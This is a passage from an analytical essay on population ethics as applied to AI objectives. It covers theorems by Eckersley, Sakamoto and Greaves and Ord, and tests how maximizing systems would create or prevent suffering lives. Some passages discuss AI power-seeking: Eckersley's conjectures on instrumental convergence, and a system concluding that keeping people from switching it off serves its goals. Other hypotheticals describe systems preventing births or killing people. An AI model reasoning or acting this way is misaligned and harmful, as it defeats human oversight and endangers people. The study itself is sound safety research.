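Eckersley's second alternative keeps every comparison but attaches a probability to it. The system might be 70 per cent sure that one outcome is better than another. This also has a minimum cost, which a simpler theorem by Arrhenius illustrates. Consider four populations:

- W: ten people at 100.
- X: ten people at 101 and a thousand at 1.
- Y: 1,010 people at 2.
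- Z: 1,010 people at 3.

X seems at least as good as W, because everyone in W becomes better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. Y seems at least as good as X, because its welfare is equally distributed and slightly higher on average. Z is better than Y, because everyone is better off in Z. But anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion will want some excellent population, say W, to be at least as good as Z. No complete ranking can satisfy all four judgments.

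At least one judgment is therefore false, whichever complete ranking is correct. This means the judgments' probabilities of being false must add up to at least 100 per cent, so with four judgments, at least one has a 25 per cent or greater chance of being false. In a cycle of n steps, at least one has a chance of 1/n or more. Eckersley derives the same bound algebraically from the rule that if X1 is better than X3, then X1 is better than X2 or X2 is better than X3. The designer can concentrate the doubt on one principle or spread it out, but cannot bring every chance of violation below 1/n.

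For Arrhenius's five-step cycle, the minimum is 20 per cent. If the doubt is spread evenly across the five steps, the system assigns a 20 per cent probability to the claim that adding one life at welfare −1 is better than adding 1,500 lives at welfare 1.

Such a system's behaviour depends on how it turns probabilities into actions. Eckersley suggests that it could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. If creating the good lives is 80 per cent likely to be best and the required margin is 50 percentage points, the system would create them. He also suggests that it could choose randomly among the actions that are sufficiently likely to be best, weighting each by its probability. If "sufficiently likely" means at least 10 per cent, the system would create the suffering life in one out of five such choices,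 or about 200,000 times in a million.

He argues for random choice because the resulting violations at least don't systematically favour one objective over others. This may be a good reason when the objectives are freedom and knowledge, but it is less convincing when one possible violation creates a victim and the others only forgo some benefit. The same problem arises in the negative-average test, where a system with 30 per cent confidence in the average view would create the thousand suffering lives about 30 per cent of the time if it chose at random. A system that took the most probable option would create the ten happy lives.

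#### Two conjectures about certainty and power

Eckersley thinks uncertain objectives might also make a system less inclined to seize power. Many researchers worry that systems with very different goals would take some of the same steps, such as disabling anyone who might interfere, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. He offers two conjectures about it, neither of which he proves:

- The totalitarian convergence conjecture: powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives that always favour more of something will try to disempower other agents in all or almost all cases.
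- The pluralistic non-convergence conjecture: powerful agents with mathematically uncertain objectives will not do this unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

His main support is that an agent unsure of what is right has more reason to tolerate others, and that totalitarian politics has often rested on moral certainty. If the second conjecture were true, it would matter a great deal here, because people who remained in control could stop a system from creating suffering lives.

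But the exception in the second conjecture may be very wide. People who can switch a system off could stop it from pursuing any of three goals: raising total welfare, raising average welfare or reducing suffering. A system unsure which of these matters could still conclude that staying in control would help with all of them. Uncertainty about the goal would restrain it only if it also thought that people were likely to improve its choices.

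### Rules that avoid both conclusions

Sakamoto looks for rules that avoid both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions. His first theorem shows that no ranking can do so if it also meets these four conditions:

- Minimal Equity: sharing a population's total welfare equally does not make the population worse.
- Minimal Increasing: of two perfectly equal populations of the same size, the one with higher welfare is better.
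- Extended Continuity: small enough changes in welfare never reverse a strict ranking, even between populations of different sizes.
- Monotonicity for the Addition of Zero Well-being: for any population of good lives, a large enough improvement in those lives would make up for adding one life at zero.

The proof first shows that the number of lives added at zero cannot matter. An objective that avoids the Sadistic Conclusion must rank adding one life at 0.001 at least as high as adding a million at −0.001, and adding a million at 0.001 at least as high as adding one at −0.001. As these welfare levels approach zero, continuity implies that adding one life at zero is exactly as good as adding a million at zero.

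Suppose a population has ten people at welfare 10. By the fourth condition, some improved version of it, say ten people at 20, is at least as good as the original even with a life at zero added. So the improved version is also at least as good as the original with a million lives at zero added. Sharing its 200 units of welfare equally among all 1,000,010 people gives each about 0.0002, and by Minimal Equity the result is no worse than the unequal population. Raising everyone to 0.0003 makes it better. A million lives barely worth living are therefore better than the ten good ones, and the same steps work for any population of good lives and any positive level of welfare, however low.

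Sakamoto points out that this proof doesn't need completeness, so a partial order can't meet all the conditions either. Critical-band utilitarianism with a band from 0 to 10 isn't an exception, because it can leave adding good lives and adding bad ones incomparable, while his definition of avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion requires adding good lives to be at least as good.

#### A utopia that one neutral life can ruin

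Sakamoto's second theorem gives up the fourth condition. It describes a rule that avoids both conclusions and still treats everyone equally, counts any improvement in someone's life as a gain, and never objects to transfers from the better off to the worse off. In its simplest form, the value of a population is

V = f(total welfare) + G,

where f always rises with the total but never passes a ceiling, and G is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare. To get the geometric mean of n numbers, multiply them together and take the nth root. If anyone's welfare is zero or negative, the rule sets G to zero.

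Suppose the ceiling on f is 100 and a trillion people each have welfare 100. The total is enormous, so f is practically at its ceiling. G is 100, and V is about 200. Adding one person at 0.001 hardly changes these values, but adding one at exactly zero reduces G to zero and V to about 100, and no improvement to the other lives can restore the loss. Sakamoto calls such a case a "galactic utopia" and considers the result normatively implausible.

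A maximizer in that utopia would refuse to create a billion more people at 100 if one neutral life came with them. It would also have a strong reason to stop anyone else from taking the risk. In the real world, however, it would probably rank every available outcome exactly as the total view does. The background population includes everyone who has ever lived, and at least one of them surely had a life at or below zero, so G is already zero and will stay there. That leaves only f, which always rises with total welfare.

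In such a world, the system passes the forced, prevention and negative-average tests for the same reason a total maximizer does. But it creates suffering lives as by-products, and it ranks a large enough number of barely good lives above any number of excellent ones. The rule formally avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because that conclusion compares whole populations, including ones in which nobody has ever had a bad life. The ceiling on f would still affect choices between risky options, but not the ranking of known outcomes.

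#### Absolute priority for the worst lives

Sakamoto's third theorem gives up continuity instead. Its rule first compares populations by the welfare of everyone at or below zero, so no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering life. The rule compares the good lives, using a variable-value formula, only if two populations tie on the first comparison.

An AI that maximizes this objective creates the seven good lives in the forced test, allows them in the prevention test, and adds the ten happy people in the negative-average test. It would not create a suffering life as a by-product of creating happy ones, however many there were. Of the objectives discussed so far, it protects most strongly against creating suffering for the sake of happiness.

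It also gives the system a reason to end the human future. Suppose 10¹⁶ people could live at 100, but one of them would live at −0.1. The rule ranks that future below one in which none of them exists. Real choices almost never leave the amount of suffering exactly unchanged, so the good lives would almost never affect what the system did. The system would try to prevent births everywhere and would kill people to prevent suffering among their descendants, as long as those killed still had lives above zero overall.

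The rule can still lead a system to create suffering lives. The system would create a life with welfare −50 if doing so relieved 60 units of suffering among people who would remain below zero, and if it had no better way to relieve that suffering. Sakamoto rejects the rule because, under it, adding one person with slightly negative welfare makes a population worse no matter how much the happy people's lives improve.

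Meeting a list of formal conditions does not guarantee good behaviour. In a later theorem, Sakamoto describes a rule that satisfies his standard conditions and avoids even stricter versions of both conclusions, yet he calls it absolutely unacceptable. The rule ranks every smaller population above every larger one, so a system maximizing it would prevent as many births as it could.

### Forbidding the act instead of changing the ranking

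A designer could leave the objective unchanged and forbid the system from creating suffering lives. Moral theories often contain side-constraints, which Greaves describes as limits on how far people should let considerations of the good guide them. A side-constraint removes some acts from the option set without ranking outcomes, and the system then maximizes over the remaining options.

A prohibition on creating suffering lives gives different results from the other objectives when suffering will occur whatever the system does. Suppose somebody else will create five lives at −50 unless the system creates one such life. A total maximizer creates the one, and so does a system with Sakamoto's absolute priority for the worst lives, because both count suffering the same regardless of who causes it. A system under the prohibition refuses, and five people suffer instead of one. Some people will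 think this is wrong, but the refusal also makes the system harder to manipulate, because nobody can get it to create suffering lives by threatening to create more.

With the prohibition, a critical-level maximizer passes the forced and prevention tests, and an average maximizer in the negative-average test has to choose the ten happy lives. But the prohibition does not change the system's objective. The critical-level maximizer still ranks preventing the seven births above allowing them, and will prevent them by some permitted means if it finds one.

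A prohibition on creating lives below a set welfare level can provide a safety margin, as a positive critical level does, without giving the system a reason to stop other people from having children whose welfare would be positive but low. Suppose the system follows the total view but may not create anyone whose measured welfare is below 2. If its measurements are 1 unit too high, it still creates nobody whose actual welfare is below 1. It has no reason to stop other people from having children with welfare of 1, because the total view counts them as gains. If the system must create either one life at −50 or seven at 1, the prohibition rules out both, so the system needs a fallback rule. If the fallback is the total view, it would create the seven good lives.

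#### Risk

A strict prohibition on creating suffering lives would stop the system from creating almost anyone. Suppose each new life has an independent one-in-a-million chance of welfare below zero. A system that must be certain of avoiding suffering lives could not create even one person. The chance that a group contains at least one suffering life is about 0.1 per cent for a thousand people, 63 per cent for a million, and more than 99.99 per cent for ten million.

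The designer could allow only acts with less than a 1 per cent chance of creating a suffering life. This would permit the system to create up to about 10,000 people at a time. But it could still create a million people in a hundred groups of 10,000, each with a risk just under 1 per cent, and the total risk would be the same 63 per cent. A limit on the combined risk of all its acts would prevent this, but the system would eventually reach the limit and have to stop.

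Applying the threshold to each life separately avoids both problems but permits suffering on a large scale. If the system may create anyone whose chance of a bad life is at most one in a million, it could create 10¹⁶ people at that risk, and about ten billion of them would suffer. A rule that forbids only lives with negative expected welfare would be even weaker. In the by-product case, where a process yields one mind at −50 for every mind at 100, each new mind has an expected welfare of 25, so the rule would let the system run the process without limit.

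A prohibition can still rule out deliberately creating a particular mind that the system knows will suffer, as in the forced case and the useful station. It gives much less protection against suffering lives that arise as by-products of large-scale expansion, which would probably be more common, judging by the comparison with the total view.

#### Indirect effects

A prohibition on creating suffering lives also has to define "creating". If it covers only minds that the system starts itself, an average maximizer in a miserable world could still raise the average by paying a company to start minds that suffer less than average, or by publishing a design for them that it expected others to use.

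If the definition of creating a suffering life covers every foreseeable effect of an action, the objective forbids almost everything. Building a road changes when people meet and have children, and therefore who is born. Over enough generations, some people who would not otherwise have existed will have bad lives, and some who would have suffered will never exist. Not building the road has the same kind of effects.

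The designer might respond by forbidding only acts that increase the expected number of suffering lives compared with doing nothing. The system would then compare numbers of victims across outcomes, much as Sakamoto's absolute-priority rule compares amounts of suffering. It would have to reject a project that would benefit billions if the project added even a tiny fraction of one expected victim. It would also be allowed to create one victim to prevent two others, which the original prohibition was meant to rule out. A workable version would probably distinguish what the system intends from what it merely foresees, and people would then need a way to check its intentions.

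### Weighing several axiologies by credence

Another response to disagreement is to let every plausible axiology have some influence. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) study a rule that treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The rule multiplies the value each axiology gives an option by the credence, or degree of confidence, in that axiology. They call the sum of these products the option's expected moral value.

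Expected moral value differs from Eckersley's probabilities, which measure how likely one outcome is to be better than another but not how much better it would be. Because expected moral value gives every option a single number, it produces another complete ranking. Eckersley notes that weighing theories by probability does not escape the impossibility results.

Greaves and Ord find that the total view tends to determine the choice when populations are large, even if the credence in it is very low. Suppose a system has 99 per cent credence in the average view and 1 per cent in the total view, and can add one person with welfare 1 to N people with welfare 10. On the total view, this is a gain of 1 for any N, but on the average view it is a loss of 9/(N + 1), which shrinks as N grows. Weighted by credence, the gain is 0.01 and the loss is 8.91/(N + 1), so the system adds the person once N exceeds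 890. Variable-value views lose influence in the same way.

More realistic choices can produce the same result. Greaves and Ord compare the total view with a view on which only people who already exist count. They suppose that humanity could last another million years, with seven billion people per century. They also suppose that the present generation could reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime welfare. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on the other view, so credence in the total view needs to be only about 1 per cent of credence in the other to favour the sacrifice. In their example of settling 100,000 planets, the ratio is a hundred million to one.

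#### What this does to the hazard

In the negative-average test, even a small credence in the total view is enough to prevent the choice of suffering lives. Adding the thousand lives at −5 raises the average by about 4.5 but lowers the total by 5,000. Adding the ten lives at 10 raises the average by 1.8 and the total by 100. With 99 per cent credence in the average view and 1 per cent in the total view, the expected moral value of adding the suffering lives is about −45, and that of adding the happy lives is about +3.

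Critical-level views keep their influence in large populations because each added life counts for as much as the last. Greaves and Ord show that splitting credence among several of these views has the same effect, in large populations, as holding a single view whose critical level is their credence-weighted average. A system with 40 per cent credence in the total view, whose critical level is 0, and 10 per cent in a critical level of 10 would behave as if the critical level were 2. It passes the forced and prevention tests, since seven lives at 1 count as −7 and the suffering life counts as −52. But it would create the suffering life instead of 53 lives at 1. Any credence in a positive critical level brings back a weaker form of the Sadistic Conclusion, unless credence in a negative level exactly cancels it.

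Whether the system would try to create more lives or prevent them depends on the same average. If the effective critical level is 2 and the people who might settle space would have a welfare of 50, the system has a strong reason to expand and to accept suffering lives as by-products. If their welfare would be 1, each life would count as −1 instead of +48, so the system would have a reason, though a much weaker one, to prevent them from existing. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that mediocre lives or high critical levels could reverse their conclusions in this way.

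#### Comparing the sizes of the stakes

All these calculations assume that one unit of average welfare matters as much as one unit of total welfare, which neither view requires. If a unit of average welfare counted a million times as much, the system in the first example would add the person only once N exceeded about 891 million. The total view would still determine the choice in a large enough population, provided that the conversion rate doesn't change with population size.

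That condition matters because Tarsney and Thomas show that the average view ranks additions to a large population as a critical-level view would, with c equal to the background average. One new life barely changes a large population's average, so the average view would have little influence alongside the total view. A designer might think this unfair and multiply the average view's values by the population size. In a large world with an average of −10, a system with equal credence in the scaled average view and the total view would then have an effective critical level of −5, so it would count a new life at −4 as a gain of 1. This choice about how to compare theories could restore the danger that credence in the total view had removed.

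Greaves and Ord describe several ways to make the comparison. One is to find cases where two theories agree, such as the value of helping someone who already exists, and set the scales equal there. Others adjust the scales so that each theory has a similar spread of values across the options. With these adjustments, they say, it is much harder for one theory to dominate, and whether one does depends on details such as which options the calculation includes.

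Greaves and Ord also take seriously the objection that a view held with very little confidence shouldn't control everything. Expected-value reasoning seems to recommend giving money to a mugger who promises a large enough reward, however unlikely he is to deliver it. They reply that the total view differs from the mugger's promise because the state of the debate doesn't justify a credence in it much below 1 per cent, and people sensibly insure their homes against less likely events. They accept that the objection is stronger against conclusions resembling the Repugnant Conclusion, which their rule implies even at arbitrarily low credences.

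The obvious alternative, following the most probable axiology, can be more dangerous. A system with 40 per cent credence in the average view, 30 per cent in the total view and 30 per cent in a positive critical level would follow the average view. In the negative-average test, it would create the thousand suffering lives despite having 60 per cent credence that doing so was worse than adding nobody.
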